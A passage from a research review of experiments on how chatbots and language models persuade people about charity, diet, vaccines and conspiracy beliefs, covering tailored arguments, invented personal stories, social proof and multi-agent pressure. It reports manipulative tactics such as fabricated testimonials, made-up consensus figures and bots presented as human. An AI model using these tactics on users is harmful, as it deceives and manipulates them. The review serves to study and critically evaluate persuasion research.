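Paying participants secures attention that a charity or campaign might not get. In the study by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, the typical political conversation lasted 14 minutes, which the researchers say would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. People who would never sign up for such a conversation might also respond differently. However, participants in the earlier study could have left with their full fee after two turns but stayed for seven on average, so payment wasn't the only thing keeping them there. An eight-week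 field experiment has since tested persuasion in more ordinary chatbot use.

Ceiling effects can hide persuasion. Someone who starts at 95 out of 100 can rise by only five points, however good the argument. This may have happened in the larger German hotel. To avoid a ceiling, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues chose issues with moderate support for one part of their study. Across the conditions they tested, the average effect was 9.4 points for everyone and 15.2 for people who had disagreed at the start. Chen and colleagues avoided the ceiling in their second experiment by having the chatbots argue only against what each person already believed, so their results shouldn't be compared with an average for a whole population.

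Some studies ask people how convincing a message was instead of measuring whether it changed their minds. Dalmiere and colleagues define persuasion as the change in a person's position to avoid relying on such ratings, since a reader can admire an argument without being persuaded by it. Ratings are also a poor guide to why a message worked. After a fundraising chat, participants in the study by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues rated the AI above professional canvassers on all 14 questions about its methods, from stirring emotion to helping them plan. The researchers suspect that the higher ratings partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced. Even a real change of attitude may not lead to a donation or a signature.

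### Language models in place of people

Experiments with thousands of people are slow and expensive, and some, such as testing how well a model plays a con artist, would be unethical. Researchers therefore sometimes use another language model in place of the person being persuaded, or to judge the persuader's messages.

Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, compared such stand-ins with individual people. They asked 391 people in the UK for their views on a universal basic income, penalty shoot-outs in football and weight-loss drugs, before and after reading three Reddit comments on each. Six language models then simulated each participant, using that person's demographic details, personality scores and starting view. Five of the six had no overall bias in either direction, but their predictions for individuals were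 off by an average of 0.64 to 0.82 points on a five-point scale.

The simulated participants also changed their views more often than real participants did, but by less, and most of them moved towards neutral answers. When the models had to generate the starting views as well, the simulation failed altogether. All six models also failed to predict which comments people would find convincing, which may be the most serious fault for anyone designing a persuader. If the Village Schools Fund used simulated survey-takers to choose between Grace and the exercise books, it might well choose wrongly.

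*A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) notes in its review of earlier studies that simulations may predict the direction of an effect but not its strength.

Testing a persuader on a bot can also make it look less persuasive than it is with people. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which a persuader had to get a target to choose one of three policies by revealing selected facts. One target was a bot programmed to respond only to facts that bore on its assigned values, so it ignored rhetoric that people respond to. When those values were hidden, OpenAI's model o3 did no better than chance, while human persuaders did moderately well. With people as the targets, o3 did better than the human persuaders, although its lead was statistically clear only when the persuader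 could see what the target valued.

Automated tests of persuasiveness rank the same models differently. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine published tests on 15 models, using the same persuadee model and the same judge model wherever a test needed them. Seven models came first on at least one test. Among the eight tests that gave stable results, the average correlation between rankings was 0.25 for all 15 models and zero for the five most advanced, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

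A model's score on a persuasion test depends on both its ability and its willingness to persuade. Claude Fable 5.1 ranked in the top two on four of the five tests of honest persuasion and in the bottom two on all three stable tests of manipulation. In one of those, a game of tricking someone into saying a codeword, it scored zero because it refused every time. GPT-5.6 Sol rarely refused outright, but when asked to argue for a false claim, it corrected the claim in 64% of its answers. When it did argue for the claim, it convinced the simulated persuadee 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. A low score on such a test may therefore reflect good safeguards, and the model could be very persuasive if someone removed them.

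Judge models do somewhat better. In 77% of 211 pairs of arguments, the judge model agreed with people about which argument was more convincing. But the comparison did not test whether either argument changed anyone's mind.

### Seven studies and one average

All these choices affect the results when researchers pool experiments. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined studies that compared language models directly with human persuaders. The search, which ended in May 2025, found 112 separate records, but only seven studies met the conditions for inclusion. These had 17,422 participants and yielded 12 estimates.

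To combine results measured on different scales, the meta-analysis converted each one to Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of people's scores. The pooled figure was 0.02 in favour of the models, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If scores on a scale from 0 to 100 typically spread 25 points around their average, a g of 0.02 is half a point.

On average, the models and the humans were about equally persuasive, but chance would not explain about 76% of the variation between the estimates. The studies covered live political debates, short vaccination messages and propaganda, and the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7. Some studies measured support for a policy, and one measured whether people followed advice in a quiz. For one study of vaccination messages, the meta-analysis had to use ratings of how effective the messages seemed.

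Hölbling and colleagues then tested whether the model, the format and the topic might account for the differences between studies. None had a statistically significant effect on its own, but together they explained 82% of the variation. In this combined analysis, the models did better against humans in conversations than in single messages, by 0.49, or about 12 points on the same imaginary scale. They also did better on health than on politics, and GPT-4 did better than Claude 3.

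The advantage of conversation is consistent with the direct experiment with 200-word messages, but the combined analysis is fragile. It estimates six numbers from only 12 results, and the researchers warn that it may be overfitting, meaning that it describes the quirks of these particular studies. It also ranks GPT-3 as more persuasive than its successor GPT-4, which is one sign of a problem. The analysis leaves out the experiments in which AI clearly beat debaters and campaign adverts, which used newer models in live conversations, because they came after the search for studies had ended.

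## Experiments with scripted chatbots

Researchers tested persuasive chatbots well before language models could generate their dialogue. In *Persuading Users through Counseling Dialogue with a Conversational Agent*, Schulman and Bickmore had 47 people discuss exercise with a program called Elizabeth, choosing from two to six prepared replies at each turn. Participants ranked ten statements about exercise by personal importance before and after the conversation. They ranked advantages such as feeling less stressed higher afterward.

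Some participants, chosen at random, first made small talk with Elizabeth about the weather and how they were. The researchers expected this to build trust and make the arguments more persuasive, but it made them less persuasive. With a text-only Elizabeth, the advantages rose by 0.20 places on average after small talk and by 0.41 without it. The gap was wider when Elizabeth was an animated character that spoke. Each group had only 9 to 13 people, so the sizes of these effects are very uncertain. Friendly conversation didn't help later chatbots much either.

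### Ten ways of asking for money

To build a more persuasive chatbot, Wang and colleagues first recorded people trying to persuade others. Their 2019 dataset, PersuasionForGood, contains 1,017 typed conversations between pairs of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. One worker in each pair, chosen at random, received tips and sample sentences and was asked to persuade the other to give part of their pay to Save the Children. The other worker, the persuadee, knew only that the conversation would be about a charity. After at least ten turns, both privately entered a donation amount. In the end, 54% of persuadees and 42% of persuaders gave something.

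Four research assistants then labelled every sentence in 300 of the conversations. They distinguished seven kinds of appeal and three kinds of question. The last column shows how strongly each strategy was associated with giving. A positive number means persuadees gave more often when persuaders used the strategy more.

| Strategy | What the persuader does | Association with giving |
|---|---|---|
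| Personal story | Tells of a donor's or beneficiary's experience | 0.36 |
| Donation information | Explains how to give and where the money goes | 0.31 |
| Logical appeal | Gives reasons and evidence | 0.06 |
| Foot-in-the-door | Starts with a small request | 0.06 |
| Emotion appeal | Stirs feelings such as empathy, anger or guilt | 0.03 |
| Self-modeling | Says that they will give themselves | −0.02 |
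| Credibility appeal | Cites the charity's record | −0.11 |
| Question about the charity | Asks whether the persuadee knows it | 0.11 |
| Question about the persuadee's life | Asks about children or past giving | 0.02 |
| Question about the task | Asks for opinions and expectations | −0.004 |

Only donation information had a statistically significant association with giving. Personal stories had a larger coefficient, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out chance. Self-modeling and logical appeals had almost no association with giving.

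Persuaders chose their own strategies, so these figures don't measure how much each strategy persuaded people. Wang and colleagues point out that people who already meant to give may have asked how to do it. Donation information would then appear in successful conversations whether or not it persuaded anyone. The result could also be due to chance, since with ten strategies there is a roughly 40% probability that at least one would look significant even if none had any effect.

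The same problem affects the search for strategies that suit particular people. Emotional appeals, for example, seemed to work better on extroverts. But the team tested ten strategies against seven measures of personality and decision style, and against moral values. The 70 tests of personality and decision style alone should produce three or four false positives, and the team warns against reading much into the results.

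Of the 236 persuadees who agreed in the chat to donate, 88 gave nothing and 22 gave less than they had promised.

### Who people thought Jessie was

Shi and colleagues built their chatbot Jessie from these conversations. It followed a fixed agenda and reused the volunteers' sentences, including personal stories that were false when a program told them, which is an ethical problem. Its weakest part was sorting people's messages. The trained classifier put 62% of test messages into the right category, and hand-written rules raised this to 84%.

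The experiment split 790 people into eight groups of about 100, in a two-by-four design. Half saw the name "Jessie" beside every message and half saw "Jessie (bot)". Jessie also opened in one of four ways: with no questions, with two about charities, with two that were more personal, such as "Do you have kids?", or with all four. Everyone then got the same series of appeals, so the experiment can't show whether the story or the reasons worked better. It also had no comparison group without appeals.

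Overall, 45% of participants gave. The groups that heard no questions gave slightly more often than the others, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

The label barely affected whether people believed they had been talking to a human. Afterwards, 36.1% of those who had seen "Jessie (bot)" thought so, compared with 34.3% of those who had seen only "Jessie". People who thought Jessie was human had about 55% higher odds of donating, roughly the difference between 42% and 53% of people giving. Personal questions also seemed to work better on them.

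The experiment doesn't establish that passing for human makes a chatbot more persuasive. The researchers randomly assigned Jessie's label, but not whether participants believed Jessie was human, which they asked about after the conversation. One participant decided that Jessie was a program because it "wouldn't take my answer and kept asking repeatedly". If Jessie misread a message, the person could both realize it was a program and become too annoyed to donate. In that case, the bad conversation would have prevented the donation, not the belief that Jessie was a program.

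Shi and colleagues also repeated the analysis with only the people who believed the label they saw, and among them "Jessie (bot)" did reduce giving. But this loses the benefit of random assignment, because one group now includes only people who thought Jessie was human and the other only people who thought it was a bot. The analysis therefore largely repeats the comparison between people with different beliefs about Jessie.

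Later experiments were a better test because they varied what people were told about the speaker. In one, described in PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, a language model argued against each participant's belief in a conspiracy theory or another unsupported idea. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 12 percentage points, whether the researchers had described the speaker as an AI or as a human expert. A more human-like tone made no measurable difference either. *Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs*, which compared a human label with an AI label among 367 people, concludes that chatbots work "despite being perceived as AI", which suggests that the AI label may make them somewhat less persuasive. Neither experiment asked for money or relied on personal questions, where a human identity could matter more.

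### Arguments as a graph

Jessie followed its agenda regardless of why a person refused. Another group of researchers wanted chatbots that could respond to people's reasons, so they used a tool from computer science called an argument graph. Each point in the graph is an argument, and an arrow from one argument to another means that the first is a counterargument to the second. The graph is written $G = (A, R)$, where $A$ is the set of arguments and $R$ is the set of arrows, each an ordered pair of arguments.

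Suppose a program is trying to persuade someone that "You should eat less meat". Its arguments can be drawn as a diagram in which an arrow from one argument to another means that the first attacks the second. An arrow runs from the objection "Meat tastes good" to the program's claim. Another runs to the objection from the reply that raw meat tastes of little and the pleasure comes from cooking and seasoning. The reply defends the claim by attacking the objection. *Computational Argumentation-based Chatbots* (Castagna, Kökciyan and colleagues, 2024) summarises the standard theory, in which an argument stands only if something defends it against every counterargument.

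A person can accept an argument and still not care about it. Someone who never thinks about the climate may agree that cattle farming destroys forests and keep eating beef. Researchers therefore also label arguments with the concerns they touch on, such as health or the environment, so that a program can choose arguments that matter to the person it is trying to persuade.

Chalaguine, Hamilton and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of Argument Type and Concerns in Argumentation with a Chatbot*, tested this idea on meat eaters. They collected reasons for eating meat from 40 people and counterarguments from meat eaters and vegetarians, then kept the counterarguments that other participants thought made their point best. They did not check whether the arguments were true.

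A conversation with the tailored chatbot might go as follows. A man says that he probably wouldn't cut down on meat. He says health concerns him more than the environment or animals, and picks "It tastes good" from a list of reasons for eating meat. The chatbot replies with a health argument, for instance that eating less meat lowers cholesterol and therefore the risk of heart disease. He clicks "disagree", the chatbot asks why, and he types that his cholesterol is fine. The program can't interpret his answer, so it checks only the length, may ask him to say more, and goes on to the next health argument. After twelve arguments, it asks again whether he would cut down. If he now says that he might, he has moved one step on a five-step scale.

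The cholesterol argument doesn't address his point about taste. The team had left out direct rebuttals because they were unpopular. In a survey, 100 meat eaters picked only 6% of the rebuttals offered as appealing, compared with about half of the arguments about consequences. So this chatbot used concerns but made little use of the arrows in a graph.

The baseline chatbot also gave twelve arguments but ignored the person's concern, so only half of them matched it. Fifty people talked to each version:

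| | Tailored chatbot | Baseline chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary version | 0.64 steps | 0.20 steps |
| Version that pressed people who agreed | 0.44 steps | 0.10 steps |

The second version of the chatbot asked "Why do you eat meat then?" whenever someone agreed with an argument, which irritated many participants. Ten of the 100 people who talked to a baseline chatbot became less willing to cut down on meat, compared with none of the 100 who talked to a tailored one.

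This bears on the old dispute about the photocopier study, in which Langer and colleagues thought that almost any reason would do for a small favour. Here everyone heard twelve reasons, and the relevant ones seem to have had most of the effect. People disagreed with about as many arguments from the baseline chatbot as from the tailored one, so they apparently accepted the irrelevant arguments without being moved by them. However, in the ordinary version anyone who disagreed had to explain why, so some may have clicked "agree" to move on. The groups were small, and the outcome was people's stated intentions straight after the chat. Among people in the ordinary version who cared more about the environment, chance could explain the advantage of tailoring.

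### A larger test of tailoring

The chatbot in Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg's *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion* (2021) used full argument graphs built from 146 arguments about whether British universities should keep charging students £9,000 a year. It always argued against the person's view. At each turn, the person selected objections from a menu, and the chatbot replied to some or all of them.

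For the tailored program, the team surveyed other people beforehand to estimate how much the public believed each argument and which concerns each argument raised. They also trained the program to predict a new user's main concerns from facts such as age and the answers to a short personality test. Before replying, the program simulated 1,000 ways the conversation could continue. It gave each one two scores between 0 and 1, one for how well its arguments matched the person's concerns and one for how strongly the person would probably believe the program's conclusion at the end, and multiplied them.

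The estimate of how strongly a person believes an argument depends on whether they also believe a counterargument. In one of the paper's examples, a person's belief in an argument starts at 0.8. They also believe a counterargument at 0.6, which lowers the first belief to 0.8 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.32. If the program then attacks the counterargument, the estimate rises to 0.71. It stays below 0.8 because the researchers assumed that an argument rarely recovers all the belief it has lost.

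The tailored program changed people's beliefs very little more than a baseline program that chose its replies at random. On a scale from −3 to 3, the 126 people who talked to the tailored program moved by an average of 0.162, and the 119 who talked to the baseline moved by 0.139. On a scale from 0 to 100, that difference is less than half a point. Hadoux and colleagues emphasise that only the tailored program changed beliefs by a statistically significant amount. However, they tested each program's change separately, and finding a significant change for one program but not the other doesn't show that the two differ. In conversations where the program had answered every objection, the random program did slightly better.

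Those conversations also show that answering every objection doesn't always persuade people, even though it counts as a win under the rules of the graph. Of the people whose objections the tailored program had fully answered, 44% either didn't change their minds or moved further away.

Tailoring seemed to help much more in the meat experiment than in the fees experiment. This may be because the meat chatbot asked people what they cared about, whereas the later program had to guess. The baselines may also have contributed. The random program in the fees experiment still chose among replies to an objection the person had just ticked, so most of what it presented was already relevant, while the baseline meat chatbot used half its arguments on something the person had said mattered less to them. If this explanation is right, the main gain comes from answering the doubt a person has, and elaborate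 profiling adds little. But nobody has tested the two designs side by side, and the meat result could be an overestimate from a small study.

### Answering doubts about GMOs and vaccines

In *Scaling up interactive argumentation by providing counterarguments with a chatbot*, Altay, Schwartz and colleagues (2022) built a chatbot that answered the most common arguments against genetically modified organisms (GMOs). People clicked on the arguments that interested them. Comparison groups read a short description of GMOs, a statement that scientists agree GMOs are safe, or a single list of all the arguments and answers.

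The statement about scientists, a sort of social proof, improved attitudes somewhat, and the detailed answers improved them much more. People who started out most hostile changed most. But the chatbot did no better than the list. *Using dialogues to increase positive attitudes towards COVID-19 vaccines* (Brand and Stafford, 2022) reviews the experiment and reports that people did tend to click on the arguments that worried them. It adds that readers of the list spent longer on it on average, which may have made up for its lack of interaction.

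*Information delivered by a chatbot has a positive impact on COVID-19 vaccines* (2021) describes a later chatbot, which Altay built with another group of colleagues to answer 51 common questions about the vaccines for French users. *Chatbot for addressing COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy*, a press release from the French national research organisation CNRS, compares 338 people who used the chatbot with 305 who read a short paragraph. After a few minutes with the chatbot, the number of people with positive views had risen by 37% and refusals had fallen by 20%, while the paragraph changed almost nothing. These are relative changes; in absolute terms, refusals fell by 7 percentage points, from 36% of users to 29%.

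The paragraph was only 90 words long, so chatbot users had generally read more and spent more time. Only chatbot users could ask "Why should I trust you?" Brand and Stafford tried to separate these influences. They recruited 716 people in Britain who opposed the vaccines or were neutral, told all of them why they could trust the information, and gave each person four written dialogues of 200 to 500 words. Half chose their dialogues and half got a random selection. Across both groups, the share who refused vaccination fell from 53% to 44%, about as much as in France, and choosing made no detectable difference. Refusals fell from 194 to 167 among people who chose and from 189 to 150 among those who didn't.

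So the vaccine chatbot probably persuaded people through the reasons it gave, and the format mattered little. The random selection also covered four areas of doubt, which gave most people a fair chance of finding their own among them. It is less clear how these chatbots affect vaccination itself. *Digital innovations in vaccination communication*, a German review, cites a meta-analysis of five randomised trials that found no significant effect of chatbots on intention to get vaccinated, although studies have found gains in knowledge and attitudes. Only one of the five trials used generative AI.

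Later work has partly overturned the finding that conversation adds nothing. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found a language model more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, though their comparison differs from Altay's, whose readers had every argument in front of them. A language model can also reply to an objection that nobody prepared for. In about one in six conversations about university fees, the person said at some point that they disagreed, but for none of the listed reasons, and the scripted chatbot had no answer. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), by contrast, each participant first wrote down why they believed a conspiracy theory, and the researchers gave the model that explanation as the opening message of the conversation.

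## Experiments on personal stories, role models and social proof

The experiment with Jessie did not test personal stories separately from other appeals. Other researchers have varied the story itself, or the number and behaviour of the other speakers in the chat. Their experiments were all much smaller than the one with 76,977 people, which also tested storytelling and norms prompts. In most of the smaller experiments, participants reported how a message felt or what they would do. Only one, with 29 participants, involved money.

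### Stories written for one reader

A language model can easily write a different story for every reader. In *Perfectly to a Tee*, Bhattacharjee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested whether this helps young adults with common negative thoughts, such as feeling they have achieved less than others. They recruited 174 online workers and 172 university students aged 18 to 25. Each person picked one of six such thoughts, rated how strongly they believed it from 1 to 7, and described their own situation. A random half then read a story that people had written for an earlier mental health programme. The other half read a version that GPT-4 had rewritten in the first person to fit their situation, with instructions not to add new advice.

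Participants in both samples rated the tailored stories as more relatable than the originals, by nearly 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. Tailoring had a smaller effect on belief. Among the online workers, belief in the negative thought fell by 0.64 points after a tailored story and by 0.26 after an original one. Among the students, it fell by 0.65 and 0.49, a gap that chance could explain. The two gaps average about a quarter of a point and are similar enough that tailoring may have worked equally well in both samples. But everyone read a story, so part of the fall may have come from writing about the problem and rating it twice. The second rating came straight after the story, so the results don't show whether the change lasted.

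Too much tailoring can make a story less believable. Some readers said the story repeated their own details so exactly that they doubted anyone else had lived through it. Others wrongly suspected that AI had written the human-written stories. On average, readers found the AI-written and human-written stories equally authentic.

Stories can also offer a role model. In theory, seeing a similar person cope with a problem makes people more confident that they could do the same. Quan, Olalere and colleagues (2026), in *When a Story Feels Like Mine*, had a language model write first-person stories about older people who make partial progress with a health habit after finding one small strategy that works. Thirty-one people aged 61 to 82 each read four stories. Two were tailored to the reader's own goals and obstacles, two were fixed, and one of each kind used gentle humour. The tailored stories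 seemed more relatable and relevant, but humour alone didn't make a story more relatable.

The design of the comparison favoured the tailored stories, though, because both fixed stories were about eating. A reader who struggled to keep up a walking habit compared a story about that habit with one about somebody else's diet, so the first was very likely to seem more relevant. Quan and colleagues did not measure whether anyone later walked more or ate better.

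They also presented the stories as posts by older adults in online communities, although a model had invented the narrators. *Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences and the Role of Transparency* describes four studies of empathy, with 985 people, for which researchers prompted ChatGPT to invent a personal story with the instruction "Write a story from your own life". In *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025), some readers found parents' stories less credible after learning that AI had generated them. One now saw them "as examples instead of real parent experiences". That seems the right way to treat them, because an invented story can help a reader imagine how something might happen but isn't evidence that it did.

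Fake testimonials are the most obvious misuse. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (2026), a review of medical misinformation, cites tests in which models wrote false health claims for different social groups, with fabricated patient and clinician testimonials. It adds that such tests show only what models can write. Researchers have to measure the effect on readers to learn whether tailored testimonials are more persuasive.

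### A fellow persuadee who gives in

A role model can also take part in the conversation. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, one chatbot argued for healthier eating while a second, called Yuu, took the participant's side and raised doubts. The experiment had four versions, with 120 people in each. The first version did not include Yuu. In the second and third, Yuu accepted the persuader's case at the third of five turns, but in only one of them did Yuu first make small talk with the participant, for five turns. In the fourth, Yuu also made small talk first but never accepted the case.

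People rated the persuader about 0.4 points more persuasive on a five-point scale when Yuu gave in than when it held out. Neither rating differed clearly from the one in the version without Yuu. The same comparison for attitudes, worked out from the differences that the paper reports, looks like this:

| Yuu's behaviour | Attitude change compared with no Yuu (five-point scale) | Clearly more than chance? |
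|---|---|---|
| Small talk, then accepts | +0.27 | No |
| No small talk, accepts | −0.16 | No |
| Small talk, then refuses | −0.36 | Yes |

The paper concludes that a human is more likely to be persuaded when a second agent accepts the persuasion, but this holds in comparison with a second agent that refuses. Compared with having no second agent, the only clear effect is that a refusing agent makes the human less likely to be persuaded. A developer who adds a second agent therefore risks making the system less persuasive, and the benefit is uncertain.

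After the chat, participants reread their own messages and rated how far they had accepted the persuasion at each turn. Among those who chatted with Yuu, acceptance jumped at the third turn, when Yuu gave in. But during the first two turns, while Yuu was raising doubts, they had been less accepting than participants who chatted without Yuu. Part of the jump may therefore have been a recovery from the effect of Yuu's objections.

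Another problem is that the experiment's attitude questions changed after the chat. Before it, people said how often they ate three meals a day or whether they considered nutritional balance. Afterwards, they said how often they would like to eat three meals, or whether they would like to consider balance in future. Most people hope to eat better than they do, so scores could rise without any persuasion. This should affect all four versions alike, so they can still be compared. Demand effects are harder to dismiss, because participants first practised judging whether an agent had accepted persuasion, and had to get seven out of ten examples right. After that exercise, many must have noticed Yuu's change of mind and could have guessed its purpose.

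Small talk helped here, although it had made the exercise adviser Elizabeth less persuasive. When Yuu gave in, participants' attitudes moved 0.43 points further if they had chatted with Yuu first. One difference is that Elizabeth did the persuading herself, while Yuu appeared to be a peer and a separate persuader stayed out of the small talk. People may follow a peer they have got to know and still distrust a friendly persuader, but no experiment has compared small talk with a peer and small talk with a persuader directly.

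### One, three or five agents

In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 94 people (93 by another count in the paper) to discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five AI agents. The agents took the participant's side on one topic and the opposite side on the other. They presented the same arguments in the same order regardless of how many agents there were.

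People who faced three agents that disagreed with them moved 0.51 points towards the agents' view on a six-point scale, while people who faced one moved 0.16 points away. Five agents did not produce a significantly larger shift than one. Song and colleagues suggest that five opponents felt so pushy that people resisted to protect their independence. That is possible, but they report no significant difference between three agents and five, so five may not have been less persuasive than three.

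When the agents agreed with them, people became more polarized, meaning here that their answers moved further from the middle of the scale. The increase was 0.58 points with five agents, 0.13 with three and 0.25 with one. Only the difference between five and three was statistically significant. The increase did not rise steadily with the number of agents, since it was smaller with three than with one. With about 30 people in each group and several outcomes to test, this uneven pattern could easily be due to chance. The five-agent group was also about seven years younger on average than the others, and younger participants tended to be easier to influence in some of the comparisons.

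The results on pressure are more consistent. One person in the one-agent group reported feeling pressure to agree, compared with four in the three-agent group and six in the five-agent group. One participant compared the agents to a high school clique. A host agent encouraged this feeling by pointing out when all the others agreed. People found the arguments about equally convincing however many agents made them. Song and colleagues conclude that the agents' agreement influenced people because they wanted to fit in, not because they took it as evidence. One might expect the opposite from Asch's experiment, where the pressure came from people in the same room. The questionnaire can't fully settle the matter, because one of its items on evidence asked only whether the agents' opinion had influenced the person's decision, which would also be true of someone who gave in to pressure.

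In a follow-up, *Multi-Agent Systems Shape Social Norms for Prosocial Behavior Change* (Feng, Song and colleagues, 2025), the group tried to turn this pressure into donations by having people discuss giving to Save the Children with five agents. The software gave the agents an ethnicity, gender, age and occupation similar to the participant's own for some people and different for others. Before and after the discussion, participants chose how much of their five-dollar payment to give, and the researchers said they would deduct that amount.

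Average gifts rose from $0.23 to $1.04 with similar agents and from $0.16 to $0.38 with different ones. People also felt more pressure from the similar agents. This fits the hotel experiment in which guests responded best to news about their own room's previous occupants, though that result later failed to replicate. But the donation experiment ended with only 29 people. Eight of 13 gave more after talking to similar agents, compared with four of 16 after talking to different ones. If one fewer person in the similar-agent group had given more, the difference would no longer have been statistically significant. The experiment also had no group without agents, so part of the increase may have come from discussing the charity or from being asked for money twice.

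### "76% of customers"

A chatbot can also state what other people do. Sample exercise messages in *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025) include the claim that "many others in your group" enjoy walking together, which gives the reader no figure to check.

In *Testing Nudging Strategies within Conversational Agents*, Rüger, Janssen and colleagues compared two ways for a chatbot to encourage sustainable shipping. In June 2025, they asked 110 students to imagine buying a hoodie for €59.99 and showed each a screenshot of a chatbot offering standard or more sustainable shipping. In one version, the chatbot said that 76% of other customers had chosen the sustainable option. In the other, that option was selected by default. The students then rated how likely they were to choose standard shipping, on a scale from 1 to 6. The average was 3.66 with the social proof and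 4.48 with the default, so social proof seemed to work better. Since no group saw a neutral chatbot, the social proof may have attracted people to sustainable shipping, or the default may have put them off it.

The students also rated the statement "I felt as if the chatbot had guided my decision", which Rüger and colleagues treat as a measure of perceived manipulation. Agreement averaged 3.89 for the social proof and 3.06 for the default. In earlier work that the researchers cited, people had expected defaults, but not social proof, to threaten their autonomy. However, a preselected box is easier to overlook than an open attempt to persuade, such as a sentence about other customers.

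Students who felt more guided were less likely to choose standard shipping, although people who feel manipulated might be expected to resist. The researchers used a mediation analysis, which separates the part of an effect that runs through another variable from the rest. The social proof raised the feeling of guidance by 0.83 points, and each extra point went with a score for standard shipping that was 0.233 lower. Multiplying the two gives a reduction of about 0.19 points through the feeling of guidance, roughly a quarter of the total reduction of 0.82.

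Rüger and colleagues conclude that social proof worked partly because it felt manipulative. They suggest that environmentally minded students may accept some steering for a cause they support, which would fit the persuasion knowledge model, in which people can recognise a tactic and still find the request fair. But the experiment controlled only which message students saw, so the feeling may have resulted from the choice. A student won over by the 76% might truthfully report afterwards that the chatbot had guided the decision. "Guided" is also a mild word that people might use about a helpful shop assistant. The study is not a good reason for a shop to make its chatbot feel more manipulative, especially as no participant paid for shipping or had to decide whether to come back.

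### A colleague, a majority or the health department

Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2025), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, compared a single example with a majority and checked whether people followed bad advice. They showed 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan, India, mock-ups of chatbot conversations that gave the same advice in four styles. For a question about when to give a tuberculosis vaccine, the neutral chatbot only stated the rule. The second chatbot said that 84% of health workers in the area followed it, the third that a local colleague named Radhika had recommended it, and the fourth that it came from health department guidelines.

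Each worker compared the styles in pairs, then said whether she would follow each of four pieces of advice, some correct and some wrong.

| Style | Preferred in paired comparisons | Would follow correct advice | Would follow wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 22 of 61 | 21 of 25 | 18 of 33 |
| Majority of colleagues | 36 of 61 | 23 of 29 | 20 of 29 |
| One colleague | 53 of 61 | 24 of 28 | 34 of 36 |
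| Health department | 11 of 61 | 35 of 39 | 2 of 25 |

The workers liked the single colleague best and accepted nearly everything attributed to her, right or wrong. They liked the health department least but caught almost all the errors attributed to it. The majority claim was not clearly more persuasive than the neutral style. When wrong answers were attributed to a majority, workers accepted 8 of 14 on routine questions and 12 of 15 on questions where the official rule was hard to apply, for example when a family resisted a hospital birth. Social proof theory predicts a difference in this direction for ambiguous situations, but the numbers are tiny.

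The example contained little story. It only attributed a statement to one person, with the words "Radhika, an ASHA in your area, said" (ASHA is the workers' job title). Its advantage therefore probably came from invoking a trusted colleague. This matches the workers' own accounts. Many said they ask another health worker before a supervisor, and one said that if a colleague nearby did something, it must be right.

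The health department's error rate may have been low because these women had trained on the official guidelines and could compare a false statement about them with what they remembered. They had no way to check what a colleague had said or what 81% of workers in the area did. Wadhwa and colleagues had made up both, as they told participants afterwards, and in one scenario they attributed opposite practices to the same 81%. People without that training might well accept a false claim about official guidelines too.

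The workers only said what they would do, and no patient was involved, so they may be less ready to act on bad advice than the table suggests. Wadhwa and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 89 randomized trials in which norm messages sent by text, poster or print had almost no effect on average. They suggest that a chatbot could make such messages feel more personal, but this idea can't be tested with static mock-ups.

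### Whether agreement among agents is evidence

Five people who independently reach the same answer provide good evidence for it, because they are unlikely all to make the same mistake. Suppose five advisers each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, their mistakes are independent, and both answers seem equally likely beforehand. If all five agree, the odds that they are right are

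$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^5 \approx 69 \text{ to } 1,$$

or nearly 99%. If the five are exact copies that always make the same mistakes, their agreement adds nothing, and the probability stays at 70%.

Most groups fall in between. When the answers of $n$ advisers have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, their average is about as reliable as that of

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent advisers. Five advisers with a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.2.

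Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested advisers that did differ from one another. Their 348 participants predicted people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. They made a first guess, saw advice from one, three or five AI advisers, and could then change their answer. Each adviser was a decision tree, a simple set of rules learned from a random part of the data, and each was right 70% of the time. With three advisers instead of one, average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% on incomes, and typical accuracy from 64% to 68% on dates. Accuracy did not clearly rise on reoffending, and five advisers brought no further gain.

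Participants were more likely to follow advice when it was unanimous. On the income task, when three advisers all contradicted the first guess, people switched 84% of the time, compared with 44% when only two did. This usually made sense, because unanimous panels were right more often. But people who had started with the right answer kept it only 21% of the time against a unanimous panel that was wrong, compared with 60% against a divided one. In panels of five, a single dissenter cut switching from 67% to 38% on reoffending and from 65% to 42% on dates. The researchers didn't choose which cases would produce agreement, so these cases may have differed in other ways. Giving the advisers faces, names and a conversational tone made no clear difference to how often people followed them.

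These participants treated agreement as evidence, while those who discussed cars and video games apparently did not. Tsuchiya and Baba point out that their own questions had right answers. The other group's doubts were also justified, because Song and colleagues had written the agents' arguments and fixed their positions in advance. The agents' agreement therefore reflected one decision by the research team. Yuu's change of mind came from an edited instruction, so it was not evidence that the case for regular meals was strong.

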